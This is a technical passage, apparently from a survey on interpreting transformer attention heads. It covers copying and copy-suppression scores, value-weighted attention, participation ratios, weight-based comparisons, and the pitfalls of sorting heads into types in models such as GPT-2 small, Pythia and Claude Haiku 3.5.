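The previous-token, BOS, entropy and induction scores all describe where a head attends. The vector a head adds to the residual stream also depends on its OV circuit, so two heads with the same attention pattern can have opposite effects. In the invented example from the first section, head I gives 0.70 of its attention to C. A copy of head I with every entry of W_O multiplied by −1 would have the same pattern and scores but write the opposite vector. If head I directly makes C more likely, the copy would make it less likely.

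Researchers measure a head's direct effect on the prediction at position i by multiplying its output there, out[i], by the model's unembedding matrix, W_U. The model uses this matrix at the end to compute its logits, the numbers it assigns to every token in its vocabulary before a softmax turns them into probabilities. The product, W_U out[i], is the head's contribution to those logits, leaving aside the final layer normalisation. It omits any effect that passes through later layers.

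### Copying scores

Olsson and colleagues base their copying score on this direct effect. They generate 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common ones, and calculate how the head's output changes each logit. They subtract the mean change, since adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and set negative values to zero, which leaves only the logits that the head raises by more than the average. They then divide the increase for the attended token by the total increase for all the tokens in the sample, and rescale the ratio to run from −1, when the head raises only other tokens, to 1, when it raises only the attended token.

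A head can get a negative score without lowering the attended token. Setting negative values to zero discards the size of any decrease, so a head that strongly suppresses the attended token can get the same score of −1 as one that leaves it unchanged and raises others. Even a head that raised all 25 tokens equally would score about −0.9.

In attention-only models, copying can also be measured from the weights. If W_E is the matrix of token vectors, the product W_U W_O W_V W_E has one row and one column for every token. Each column lists how attending to one token changes all the logits, and the diagonal contains each token's effect on its own logit. The weight-based score is

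Σλ / Σ|λ|,

where the λ are the eigenvalues of this product. A positive eigenvalue means that attending to a certain mixture of tokens raises the logits of that same mixture, while a negative one means that it lowers them. This score therefore distinguishes suppression from indifference. Olsson and colleagues checked their copying score against this measure.

Wang and colleagues test the OV circuit of a head in GPT-2 small without using the head's attention pattern. They take the residual stream at the position of a name, just after the first MLP layer, and multiply it by the head's OV matrix. This simulates a head that gives the name all its attention. They convert the result into logits and check whether the name is among the top five tokens. The copy score is the share of 1,000 samples that pass this test.

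Three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, scored above 95%, while the average head scored below 20%. Wang and colleagues call them name movers, because they supply "Mary" at the end of the sentence about Mary, John and the store. The test doesn't show whether a head attends to names in real sentences, so Wang and colleagues checked this separately. On average, the name movers gave 0.59 of their attention to the correct name. The more attention they gave a name, the more they wrote in the direction of its logit, with a correlation above 0.81.

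Both scores leave out effects that pass through later layers. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, include them by patching. They repeat a block of random tokens, then replace the first copy with unrelated tokens so that the model can't predict how the second copy continues. Next, they restore one head's output at the last position to its value on the intact text. The head's copying score is

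P(correct next token, output restored) − P(correct next token, altered text),

averaged over examples. In Llama 2 7B, this score had a correlation of 0.63 with the heads' attention to the token they should copy. Differences in attention therefore account for only about 40% of the variance in copying between heads.

Feucht and colleagues also found heads that copy whole words, which the standard induction test can't detect. When the model is about to repeat "windowpane", which it splits into the tokens "window", "p" and "ane", these heads attend to "ane", whereas ordinary induction heads attend to "window". To find them, they measured how much restoring a head's output raised the probability of a word's second token, one step before the model had to predict it. This score was not correlated with the ordinary copying score.

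A high copying score can still lead to a wrong description of a head. In a small character-level transformer trained on Nietzsche's writings, with six layers of four heads, one head in the last layer has a weight-based copying score of 0.615, compared with 0.35 for the next-highest head. On test sentences, the top-scoring head usually attends as an induction head does, although its strongest self-copying effect is on the quotation mark, which might suggest that it tracks open quotations.

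The same head's OV circuit raises the logit of a closing bracket when the head attends to an opening one. That would help the model close brackets, but the head tends to attend to the latest bracket, whether or not it still needs closing. The test used only a handful of sentences, so it isn't conclusive, but the result fits the copying measurement and doesn't support the idea that the head tracks quotations or brackets.

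### Heads that lower the attended token

GPT-2 small has heads like the sign-flipped copy of head I. Wang and colleagues found that heads 10.7 and 11.10, which they called negative name movers, attend to names as the name movers do but write in the opposite direction. When they reversed the sign of the OV matrix and repeated the copying test, these heads scored 98%, compared with 12% for the average head.

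*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains why head 10.7 can be useful on ordinary text, even though it sometimes works against the correct answer. If earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that earlier occurrence and lowers the token's logit. In "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict a repeat of "love", and suppressing it makes "war" more likely. In the sentence about Mary and John, the predicted token is correct, so the same behaviour hurts the prediction.

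McDougall and colleagues checked both halves of this account in the weights. For 84.70% of vocabulary tokens, attending to the token lowers its own logit enough to put it among the ten most suppressed tokens. In real text, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24% of cases with high attention.

McDougall and colleagues tested the QK circuit by using a token's unembedding vector as the query, which represents a confident prediction of that token. For 95.72% of tokens, the best-matching key was that token's own. The match was much weaker when they built the query from the token's input vector instead, so the head doesn't simply attend to copies of the current token. These two behaviours alone preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions. The paper doesn't explain exactly when the head becomes active or how strongly.

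Head 10.7 also has a high induction score, as Yamagiwa and colleagues point out. Copy suppression would explain this. On a repeated block of random tokens, induction heads in earlier layers correctly predict the next token. Head 10.7 then attends to the earlier occurrence of that token, which is the position used to compute the induction score. It therefore attends like an induction head, but it lowers the predicted token's logit instead of raising it.

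The pattern may be common in larger models. Olsson and colleagues found a few heads with high prefix-matching scores and negative copying scores in their models with more than 16 layers. McDougall and colleagues regard these as negative heads too, but a negative copying score alone doesn't prove suppression.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

In 2019, researchers were debating whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace compared the weights with other measures of a word's importance and found little agreement. They also searched for different attention weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged, and often found them. They concluded that the original weights could not be the explanation.

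Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that this search treats each weight as independent of the rest of the model. In a trained model, the same parameters produce all the weights, so an alternative set is weak evidence unless a model could learn to produce it. They also tested attention weights as fixed guides for a simpler network. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), the alternative weights worked less reliably in this test than the learned ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter further argued that an explanation can be useful even if others are possible.

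Part of the disagreement follows from the formula for a head's output. If two positions have the same value vector, moving attention from one to the other doesn't change the output. Even without duplicates, when value vectors have 64 entries and more than 65 tokens are visible, other attention rows always give exactly the same output. A head's output therefore doesn't determine its attention row, although the model still computes one particular row.

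Head scores still accurately describe where a trained head attends. A previous-token score of 0.9 is correct even if another attention pattern could have produced the same output. But using the score to explain a prediction requires evidence about what the head writes and whether the model uses it. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) cites a later review that found that the usefulness of attention as an explanation depends heavily on the task. *Order in the Court* (2021) mentions two ways other researchers have tried to correct the weights, by removing the part that has no effect on the output and by taking the size of the attended vectors into account.

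### Value-weighted attention

The second correction comes from Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. As with BOS, attention to any token adds little to the output if the token's vector is short, so they measure the contribution of position j as

A[i,j] · ‖W_O v[j]‖,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector.

Kobayashi and colleagues applied this measure to BERT-base, using the Wikipedia data of Clark and colleagues. Within a head, the vector lengths typically varied by about 22% around their mean. In the most variable head, they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. The separator received large weights but contributed little, because heads that gave it more attention tended to have shorter vectors for it (a rank correlation of −0.69). This supports Clark and colleagues' suggestion that heads attend to the separator when their usual function doesn't apply.

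BERT also discounts common words mainly through vector length. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75. The correlation between rarity and attention weight was only 0.06, or 0.28 with special tokens and punctuation excluded.

They also used attention in a German-to-English translation model to work out which German word corresponded to which English word, and compared the results with existing reference alignments. The weighted contributions gave more accurate alignments than the attention weights did.

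Feucht and colleagues use a slightly different version, which is easier to combine with head scores because each row still sums to 1:

weighted A[i,j] = A[i,j] ‖v[j]‖ / Σ A[i,l] ‖v[l]‖, with the sum over l from 0 to i.

Suppose the BOS value vector in the invented example has length 0.1 and all the others have length 1. For head I, the weight on BOS shrinks from 0.20 to 0.02, so the row adds up to 0.82. Dividing by this total raises the induction entry from 0.70 to 0.85. The next table gives the results for all three heads.

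| Head | BOS entry | Weighted BOS entry | Induction entry | Weighted induction entry | Total before rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| I | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| S | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

Rescaling can hide how little a head writes. Head S's weighted induction entry is six times the original, although its attention to C hasn't changed and the whole head writes little. If its BOS value vector were even shorter, the weighted row would look like that of an active head with broad attention. Reporting the total before rescaling prevents readers from mistaking head S for such a head.

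The two versions can also disagree because Kobayashi and colleagues measure the vectors after multiplying them by W_O, which can shrink some directions more than others, while Feucht and colleagues measure them before. Neither version accounts for vectors that point in opposite directions and cancel when the head adds them up. Length has no sign, so head I and its sign-flipped copy have identical weighted patterns. Value-weighted attention can therefore indicate which tokens contribute most to a head's output, but a copying test is still needed to tell whether the head raises or lowers them.

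### The variety of a head's outputs

A head can also write a lot without passing on any information about the text, if it writes the same vector every time. The participation ratio, which Xu applies to head outputs in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, measures how many different directions a head writes in across many inputs. Xu records the head's output at the relevant query position on N inputs, before multiplication by W_O, and stacks the results into a matrix with N rows. If σ_m are the singular values of this matrix (the strengths of its independent directions), then

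p_m = σ_m² / Σ σ_l², with the sum over all l, and

participation ratio = exp(−Σ p_m log p_m), with the sum over all m.

The participation ratio here is the effective number from the section on entropy, applied to directions instead of tokens. Physicists usually define it as 1/Σ p_m², which gives somewhat different values. The ratio is 1 if the outputs all lie along one direction, and it can't exceed the number of entries in the head's output.

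A strong BOS head and a previous-token head both have attention patterns that hardly depend on the text, so an attention-based measure such as Vig and Belinkov's variability score would be low for both. Their participation ratios should differ, however. The BOS head always reads the same token, so its ratio should be close to 1, while the previous-token head reads a different token on each input, so its ratio can be high.

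Xu tested the measure on a model with 51 million parameters and 128 heads, trained on children's stories. Some of the training texts mentioned a secret code and later asked for it. Early in training, at step 400, four first-layer heads had ratios between 1.6 and 2.7 on 2,000 such texts. Between steps 800 and 1,000, these heads' ratios reached 22 to 25, out of a maximum of 32, while no other head's ratio changed by more than about 12. Over the same period, the model learned to recall the code.

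The four heads had apparently stopped attending to a default position and started retrieving the code. At step 4,000, they gave the code between 0.14 and 0.27 of their attention, 42 to 95 times the baseline. Xu had chosen them using only their outputs, without specifying in advance where they should attend.

A high ratio doesn't always reflect something the model has learned. First-layer heads in Pythia start training with ratios of about 60, because their random attention mixes many tokens, and drop to between 2 and 30 by the end. Xu therefore ranks heads by a sum over training snapshots,

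Σ max(ratio − 1, 0) · Δlog(tokens seen),

which rewards heads whose ratio stays high.

The ranking can't identify a head's type. Among the top 30 heads in a 124-million-parameter model, 14 attend to the current token, 9 to the previous token and 5 to the induction target, while 2 fit none of Xu's categories. The ratio also doesn't measure the size of the output, and a large constant part can hide useful variation. For example, if a head writes a constant vector of length 10 plus a varying part of length 1 that is spread evenly over 30 other directions, its ratio is only about 1.1.

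### Recovering head types from weights

Yamagiwa and colleagues tested whether weights alone can recover head types in GPT-2 small, using the same comparison that linked previous-token heads to induction heads. They call it the Projection Kernel. The residual stream has 768 dimensions, but each head can write in only 64 of them, and its queries, keys and values each read from only 64. The Projection Kernel measures the overlap between two of these 64-dimensional subspaces. If U and U′ are matrices whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two subspaces, the formula is

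Projection Kernel = ‖UᵀU′‖²,

which is the sum of the squared entries of UᵀU′. It is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 64 for identical ones. Two random subspaces would have an average overlap of 64²/768, or about 5.3.

They compared the Projection Kernel with the Composition Score, a general form of the K-composition score from the section on induction. The Projection Kernel counts every direction in a subspace equally, while the Composition Score gives more influence to directions with large weights, so a few strong directions can dominate the score.

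The comparison used two tests. In the first, the researchers ranked pairs of earlier and later heads by how well the earlier head's output matched the later head's queries, keys or values. They then checked whether the top pairs contained heads with a known role in Wang and colleagues' name task. In the second, they compared the same kind of weights in two heads, such as the query weights, to see whether heads of the same type had similar weights. The results are areas under the precision-recall curve, which equal 1 when every correct item ranks above every incorrect one.

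| Model | Known heads: Projection Kernel | Known heads: Composition Score | Same type: Projection Kernel | Same type: Composition Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.395 | 0.265 | 0.047 | 0.013 |
| BLOOM 560M | 0.268 | 0.141 | 0.027 | 0.003 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 0.251 | 0.190 | 0.032 | 0.005 |

The Projection Kernel did better in every comparison. In GPT-2 small, 36 of the 144 heads have a known role, so a random ranking would score about 0.25 on the first test, and the Composition Score is barely above that. On the second test, 0.047 is well above chance because pairs of the same type are rare (only 15 of the 10,296 pairs are two induction heads), but it is still far too low to sort heads into types reliably.

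The Projection Kernel was also weaker at matching outputs with values, scoring 0.289 compared with 0.428 for another measure of similarity between weights. It can't distinguish a copying head from a negative one by their output weights, because multiplying W_O by −1 leaves the subspace unchanged.

Comparing weights can still point to heads worth examining. In GPT-2 small, head 4.7 had unusually high overlap with many earlier and later heads. Yamagiwa and colleagues suspected that it relays information by attending to its own position, and they confirmed from its attention pattern that it mostly attends to the current token. They needed a behavioural score as well as the weights to identify the head's type.

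## Sorting heads into types, and heads that fit no single type

A head's scores vary continuously, but researchers usually sort heads into categories, such as previous-token head or attention sink. Published rules for sorting them differ in what they measure, where they set the cutoff and how they treat a head that passes on two scores. The same head can therefore be an induction head under one rule and unclassified under another. Some heads also do several unrelated things, so a single label describes only part of their behaviour.

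### Cutoffs on attention weights

Bayat Makou and colleagues labelled all 1,088 heads in their five Pythia models, using only the attention from the last token of the copying sequence. A head qualified as a previous-token head with a score above 0.20, as a BOS sink above 0.30 and as an induction head above 0.15. To compare the three scores, they divided each by its cutoff. The largest result had to be at least 1.5 times the next largest for a head to be assigned to a single type.

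A head that fails this margin gets the label "diffuse" if its entropy is at least 3 bits, the entropy of attention spread equally over eight tokens. If its entropy is lower, the head still takes the label of its highest score, as long as that score passes its cutoff.

For example, suppose a head gives 0.42 of its attention to BOS and 0.24 to the previous token. Divided by their cutoffs, the scores are 1.4 and 1.2, and the gap between them is smaller than the required margin. If the head spreads the remaining 0.34 evenly over the other 20 tokens, its entropy is 3.02 bits and it counts as diffuse. If the 0.34 all goes to one unrelated token, the entropy is 1.55 bits and the head counts as a BOS sink, although its BOS and previous-token scores are the same as before.

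The diffuse category also contains sharp heads, because any head that passes none of the cutoffs ends up there. Head I from the first section would count as diffuse even though its entropy is about 1.3 bits, far below the limit of 3. Its induction score is only 0.04 under the main version of the rule, which uses the earlier occurrence of the current token as the target.

The 86.9% agreement from the section on induction is between this version, which uses the earlier occurrence as the target, and one that uses the token after it. Agreement could be this high even if the two versions had no induction heads in common. The published shares imply 27 induction heads with the first target, and 100 heads pass the cutoff of 0.15 with the second, so at most 127 heads would gain or lose the induction label. The other 88% would keep their labels, apart from a few that the new score might push below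 the 1.5-fold margin.

Individual labels are fairly sensitive to the settings. Halving or doubling the three cutoffs changes 7% to 35% of them, and using different words in the test sequences changes 13% to 23%. Comparisons between groups of heads are more stable. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that BOS sinks are under-represented, and previous-token heads over-represented, in the part of the copying circuit that recurs across word frequencies. They repeated the comparison with five cutoff settings in each of the five models. The result for BOS sinks was significant in all 25 cases, and the result for previous-token heads went in the same direction in all 25 and was significant in 20.

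Shares can also mislead when models differ in size. Pythia 70M has 11 previous-token heads out of 48 (22.9%) and Pythia 1.4B has 17 out of 384 (4.4%), so the share falls even though the number of these heads rises.

A percentile cutoff avoids having to choose a weight. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) uses one to check whether ten heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that respond to a user's stated opinion are induction heads. To qualify, a head must score above the 95th percentile on both prefix matching and copying. Seven of the model's 1,024 heads qualify, and none of them is among the ten.

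However, a percentile cutoff fixes the number of heads above it in advance. About 51 heads will exceed the 95th percentile of each score even in a model with no induction heads. If the two scores were unrelated, two or three heads would exceed both by chance, so some of the seven might not be induction heads. The conclusion about the opinion heads is safer, because all ten have copying scores at the level expected of a head that doesn't copy, and no reasonable cutoff would include them.

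### Selectivity and its formula

Xu uses selectivity instead of cutoffs on the weights. The printed formula in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* is

selectivity = (attention to the target positions) / (1/(T−k)),

where T is the number of tokens in the context and k is the number of target positions. The six classes are induction, previous token, duplicate token, first token, current token, and a local class for the tokens two to five positions back. As in the study of sink formation, a head's highest selectivity determines its class if it reaches 30. Xu sets higher cutoffs for the groups of heads to remove in ablation tests, at 50 for induction and 100 for the previous token.

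This formula can't have produced the published values. Attention to the target is at most 1, so the selectivity can't exceed 255 with one target in a context of 256 tokens. But the three previous-token heads described earlier have values between 23,634 and 81,792, and Xu reports 98 million for head 3.5 of Pythia 1B.

Dividing by the attention that other positions actually receive would explain these numbers. If a head gives a weight of a to a single target, the remaining 1−a is shared among T−1 other positions, and

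measured selectivity = (T−1) · a/(1−a).

With 256 tokens, a weight of 0.90 gives a value of about 2,300, and a weight of 0.99 gives about 25,000. The value of 81,792 corresponds to a weight of 0.997. Head 3.5 would have to give less than three millionths of its attention to everything except the previous token.

Two details support this explanation. Xu lists the baseline separately for each first-layer head of the 51-million-parameter model, and it is 0.003 for some and 0.004 for others, whereas the printed formula would give every head the same value. Xu also had to use higher numerical precision for early snapshots of Pythia 1B in the study of sink formation, because the baseline attention was too small for the usual 16-bit format. A 16-bit number can easily represent a fixed baseline of 1/255, or about 0.004.

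The choice of formula makes little difference at the lowest cutoff. With 256 tokens, a selectivity of 30 corresponds to a weight of 0.118 under the printed formula and 0.105 under the measured one. At a selectivity of 100, the weights are 0.39 and 0.28, so a head that gives the previous token a weight of 0.30 would pass only under the measured formula.

Extreme values also depend on the order of averaging. Suppose a head gives its target an attention weight of 0.9 on half the inputs and 0.9999 on the other half. Its measured selectivity is about 4,800 if the weights are averaged first, but about 1.3 million if selectivity is computed for each input and then averaged, with almost all of the larger value coming from the sharper half. A very large selectivity is therefore good evidence that a head is sometimes almost perfectly sharp, but weaker evidence that it always is.

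The next table applies both rules to the three heads from the first section. The last two columns give each head's highest selectivity under the measured formula, first in the original context of 6 tokens and then in a context of 256 tokens with the same weight on the target.

| Head | Weight cutoffs, target is the earlier occurrence | Weight cutoffs, target is the token after it | Selectivity, 6 tokens | Selectivity, 256 tokens |
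|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Previous-token | Previous-token | 28 | 1,445 |
| I | Diffuse | Induction | 12 | 595 |
| S | BOS sink | BOS sink | 78 | 3,995 |

With 6 tokens, only head S reaches Xu's cutoff of 30, because a selectivity of 30 requires a weight of 0.86. The required weight falls to 0.59 with the 22 tokens that Bayat Makou and colleagues use, and to 0.105 with Xu's 256. The same selectivity cutoff is therefore easier to reach in a longer context.

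Fixed weight cutoffs have the opposite problem. A weight of 0.15 is about 3 times what each token would get if attention were spread evenly over 22 tokens, and 38 times if it were spread over 256, so a head has to stand out much more in a long context to get the same label. Under either rule, changing the sequence length changes what the label means.

### Calibrating against chance

One way to choose a cutoff is to measure a head's selectivity for positions of no special interest. For each model, Xu recomputed induction selectivity 500 times, each time with a randomly chosen ordinary position as the target. The results form a null distribution, and a head whose selectivity exceeds the distribution's 99th percentile attends to the induction target more than chance would explain.

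The 99th percentile is below 2 in every model. With 256 tokens, a selectivity of 2 corresponds to a weight of about 0.008. Many heads exceed such a low threshold, as the next table shows.

| Model | Heads | Share above the 99th percentile | Heads with induction selectivity of at least 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 384 | 18.5% | 11 |
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 25.8% | 3 |
| OLMo 1B | 256 | 4.7% | 3 |
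| OLMoE 1B-7B | 256 | 27.3% | 4 |

In Pythia 1B, 33 heads exceed the noise level but only three reach 50. The null distribution can show that a weak preference is real, but a head that gives the induction target 0.01 of its attention is hardly an induction head. Xu therefore uses a selectivity of 2 only as a first filter, to choose which heads to examine more closely.

If none of the 384 heads in Pythia 410M did anything related to induction, about four would still exceed the 99th percentile by chance. A random position is also a weak control for heads that always look back by a fixed distance, so the test on a sequence without repeats is still needed.

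When Xu examines only the heads whose outputs have the highest participation ratios, between 16.9% and 19.4% of all heads fall into one of the six classes in three models with 124 to 410 million parameters. The null distribution gives 18.1% for Pythia 160M and 18.5% for Pythia 410M. Xu treats the match as strong evidence that the share of specialised heads is a structural property of the Pythia models.

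The match is weaker evidence than it appears. Xu examined 30 of 144 heads in the two smaller models and 80 of 384 in the largest. The classified share therefore couldn't exceed 20.8% in any of them, and it came out similar because most examined heads fitted some class. The two methods also count different things. The null distribution tests only for attention to the induction target, whereas most classified heads attend to the current token, the previous token or BOS. Since the shares in the three larger models range from 4.7% to 27.3%, the agreement in two Pythia models may well be a coincidence.

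### The position of the query

Xu assigned these classes from a single query position, the last of 256. To check the labels in the 124-million-parameter model, Xu repeated the classification at positions 50, 100, 150, 200 and 255. Of the 14 heads that attend mainly to the current token, 11 (79%) kept their label at all five positions, as did 7 of the 9 previous-token heads (78%). The check doesn't apply to the five induction heads, because the test sequences contain an induction target only for the repeated token at the end.

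These percentages come from very few heads, and one more change among the previous-token heads would have lowered their figure to 67%. Xu attributes most of the changes to confusion between the current and previous tokens. A head that attends almost equally to both could easily switch labels after a small shift in attention, without a meaningful change in what it does.

The length effect could contribute too. If the baseline includes only visible tokens, a head that gives the previous token 0.20 at every position has a selectivity of 64 at position 255 but only 12.5 at position 50. It would lose its label at the earlier position even though its behaviour is the same. Averaging selectivity over several positions, as Xu recommends, reduces the noise, but also reporting the weights at each position would be clearer.

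### Induction heads hidden among sinks

Assigning each head to its highest-scoring class works badly when most heads are sinks. A head that gives BOS slightly more attention than it gives the induction target counts as a sink and is left off the list of induction heads.

Head 11.14 of Pythia 410M is such a case. It has a selectivity of 287 for the first token and 124 for the induction target. If the baseline is the average over all the other positions, these correspond to attention weights of about 0.53 and 0.33. Xu's rule therefore classifies it as a BOS head, yet removing it alone halves the model's performance on the induction test.

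The weight cutoffs of Bayat Makou and colleagues would probably give this head a different label. If the induction target is the token after the earlier occurrence, the head's scores divided by their cutoffs are 1.8 for BOS and 2.2 for induction. These ratios fall short of the 1.5-fold margin, but the entropy is at most about 2.5 bits, so the higher ratio would decide the label and the head would count as an induction head. The labels differ because their induction cutoff is half their BOS cutoff, whereas Xu compares the two selectivities directly.

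To study a single behaviour, Xu uses an "all-head screen", which computes induction selectivity for every head and keeps those that reach 50, whatever their best class. In Pythia 410M, this finds 11 heads. Eight of them are outside the 30 heads with the highest participation ratio. Of the three inside, at least two have a higher selectivity for another class, because only one of the 30 has induction as its best class.

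Searching particular layers wouldn't separate induction heads from sinks either. In all three larger models, Xu found at least one BOS head in every layer that contained a head with an induction selectivity of 30 or more. This overlap is expected, since sinks make up more than half of all heads in these models.

The screen still depends on its cutoff. In Pythia 1B, it finds 3 heads at a cutoff of 50, 6 at 30 and 11 at 10. In OLMoE, it finds the same 4 heads at 30 and at 50. The cutoff matters little when a clear gap separates the scores of induction heads from the rest, as in OLMoE, and more when the scores decline gradually, as in Pythia 1B. Showing the whole distribution of scores would let readers see which case applies.

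### Heads with several behaviours

A correct label can also leave out much of what a head does. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) labels each head in a two-layer model by sorting the tokens on which that head matters. For each token, a program checks whether the head's attention fits one of four patterns, in this order: induction, matching brackets or quotation marks (a Dyck pattern), a familiar sequence of tokens with a gap in it, and a familiar sequence without a gap. The program then names the head after the pattern that explains the most tokens.

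A head can be assigned to a type even if that type's pattern explains less than half of its tokens. In the paper's example, a head counts as a Dyck head if 30% of its tokens fit Dyck patterns, 30% fit the two kinds of familiar sequence, and 40% remain unexplained. The order of the checks also matters, since a token that fits both induction and a later pattern counts only towards induction. To compensate, the researchers inspected both explained and unexplained tokens by hand.

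A single label would hide much of what head 1.4 in a four-layer attention-only model does. The head first attracted interest because in one part of a prompt it behaved like an induction head, and in another like a loose previous-token head, which attends to a few recent tokens. A later analysis covered about 5 million rows of its attention pattern, from 5,000 prompts of web text and code. A row counted as an example of a behaviour only if that behaviour accounted for at least 95% of the row's attention. Attending to a few recent tokens was the most common behaviour, followed by attending to BOS and end-of-text tokens.

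Many rows fitted none of the categories. For two tokens that consist of a line break and some spaces, which are common in code, about 87% of rows remained unclassified. Examples suggested that in most of these unclassified rows, the head consistently attends from one indented line break to an earlier one with a bigger indentation.

The analysis tested whether these behaviours affect predictions, using a separate set of prompts for each of three behaviours. It replaced the head's attention row at the relevant position with one that attends only to BOS, then compared the resulting predictions with those of the intact model.

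| Behaviour | Prompts | Correct top prediction, intact | Correct top prediction, BOS only | Probability of correct token, intact | Probability of correct token, BOS only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93% | 25% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Attention to a bigger indentation | 50 | 100% | 4% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Attention to recent tokens | 50 | 100% | 80% | 0.87 | 0.40 |

Making the same replacement at other positions in these prompts had little effect, so the losses come from what the head does at one particular position. The head's attention clearly matters in all three situations, but the prompts follow a few fixed templates, so the results don't show how often each behaviour matters in ordinary text. They also don't establish that the head uses three separate mechanisms. Looking for a similar earlier line break and looking for the token after an earlier copy could share part of a mechanism,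 and how the head implements either is still unknown.

An average over inputs weights each of a head's behaviours by how often the test text triggers it. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to the previous token at the 20% of positions where a word continues, 0.9 to the induction target at the 10% where a token has recurred, and 0.9 to BOS everywhere else. Averaged over all positions, its scores are 0.18 for the previous token, 0.09 for induction and 0.63 for BOS, which makes it a BOS sink under the rule of Bayat Makou and colleagues. The same head would have an induction score of 0.9 on a repeated block of random tokens and would look like a previous-token head on a list of long chemical names.

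Each of the three labels would be accurate for the text that produced it, but would not predict the head's behaviour on the other two texts. A better description reports the share of rows that each behaviour explains and the share left unexplained. This still relies on a list of behaviours drawn up in advance, and head 1.4's attention to bigger indentations was found only because someone looked at the rows that no behaviour on the list explained.

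### When different behaviours may be one

Researchers call a head polysemantic if it implements several unrelated behaviours. Luger and colleagues describe an especially clear case in an early layer of Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier work had studied this head because it attends from one line break to the previous one, which helps the model keep track of line width. On a wider range of text, the head also attends between parts of the same year or long word. The model splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, such as "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second to the first. In "interpretability", it attends from "ability" to "interpret".

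In both examples the head attends one token back, so a previous-token score on natural text would count the years and the words together and leave out the line breaks. On random tokens, where neighbouring tokens rarely form a year or a word, the score could miss both.

To test whether the head itself distinguishes the three behaviours, Luger and colleagues collected its queries, keys and outputs for the pairs of tokens where it wrote the most. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in each set of vectors. Luger and colleagues treat such clusters as a source of hypotheses, because the directions with the most variation aren't necessarily the ones that determine attention. They haven't done a more direct test, which would be to build three heads that each reproduce one behaviour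 and together reproduce the original.

A behaviour that looks simple can have unexpected limits. When Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. They had not found this limit through the example texts or their analysis of individual attention weights.

Another head in the same model is much harder to describe. It was known for selecting the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts on which it was most active contained such a question. Its queries, keys and outputs form one continuous cloud without clusters. Luger and colleagues therefore looked at which internal features determine its attention. In a multiple-choice question, a feature indicating that the model is about to answer matches a feature that marks the correct answer. Different features match in a function that classifies sentiment and in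 a dialogue between two speakers, but in each pair, one feature marks some content as relevant and the other indicates that the model is about to produce content of that kind. The head then copies the relevant content.

In the residual stream, the "correct answer" feature is nearly perpendicular to other features that mark relevant content, but the head's key weights map them all to similar directions. The head therefore seems to respond to them in much the same way. In the polysemantic head, the features that the key weights map close to a feature for years are all about years too.

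Their best guess is that the answer-selection head has a single, very general behaviour, but they aren't fully convinced. They have looked at only a few examples, and "attends to relevant content" is too vague to test because almost any example can be made to fit it. A precise description would predict where the head attends in a new text, and researchers could count how often it was wrong. The number of behaviours a head has therefore depends partly on how general a description one accepts.

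Luger and colleagues came closer to a testable description for a head that attends mostly between places, people and teams. They wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the five is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any other city, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The head's weights fit this result. A country's vector in the residual stream is somewhat similar to those of its own cities, but the head's query for a country points away from those cities' keys.

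This rule accounts for only part of what the head does in real text. In one passage about Zambia, the head gave 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had written information about Zambia at the position of that "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. No score based only on the tokens at the two positions could explain this, because the attention depended on information that isn't in the token itself.

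A head can also have one clear behaviour that none of the standard scores captures. Head 1.5 of GPT-2 small attends to other words in the same category, for example from "cat" to "dog" or from "red" to "blue". It avoids the word itself and any repeats of it, so its duplicate-token score should be very low. If the text contains no other member of the category, it attends to BOS. Few words in a block of random tokens have a partner in the same category, so the head would probably look like a sink there.

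The weights explain how the head avoids identical words. Position hardly matters to this head, so a word's match with itself depends on its token vector x, as processed by the first MLP layer. Leaving aside scaling, this match is

xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x = Σ λ_m (p_m · x)², with the sum over m,

where the λ_m and p_m are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the symmetric part of W_Qᵀ W_K. If every λ_m were positive, the match could never be negative. In this head, 33 of the 64 non-zero eigenvalues are negative, and they lower a word's match with itself. Scaling up the negative eigenvalues makes the head avoid identical words more strongly, while scaling them down weakens the effect. In both cases the head still groups words by category.

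A head that falls back to BOS when its usual target is absent could be described as having one behaviour or two. A head can follow the rule "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" by giving A a higher dot product than B. Labelling each target separately would count this as two behaviours, although a single comparison produces both. Luger and colleagues say it isn't yet known how often heads use competition between keys in this way.

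### One behaviour spread over several heads

Several heads may also implement a single behaviour together, which is the opposite of one head having several behaviours (a polysemantic head). Luger and colleagues call this attention superposition when the behaviour is hard to recognise in any one head and emerges only from their combined effect. They suspect it occurs, but know of no confirmed example in a real language model. Forms of it can occur in small artificial models, but it isn't clear that these resemble anything in real heads.

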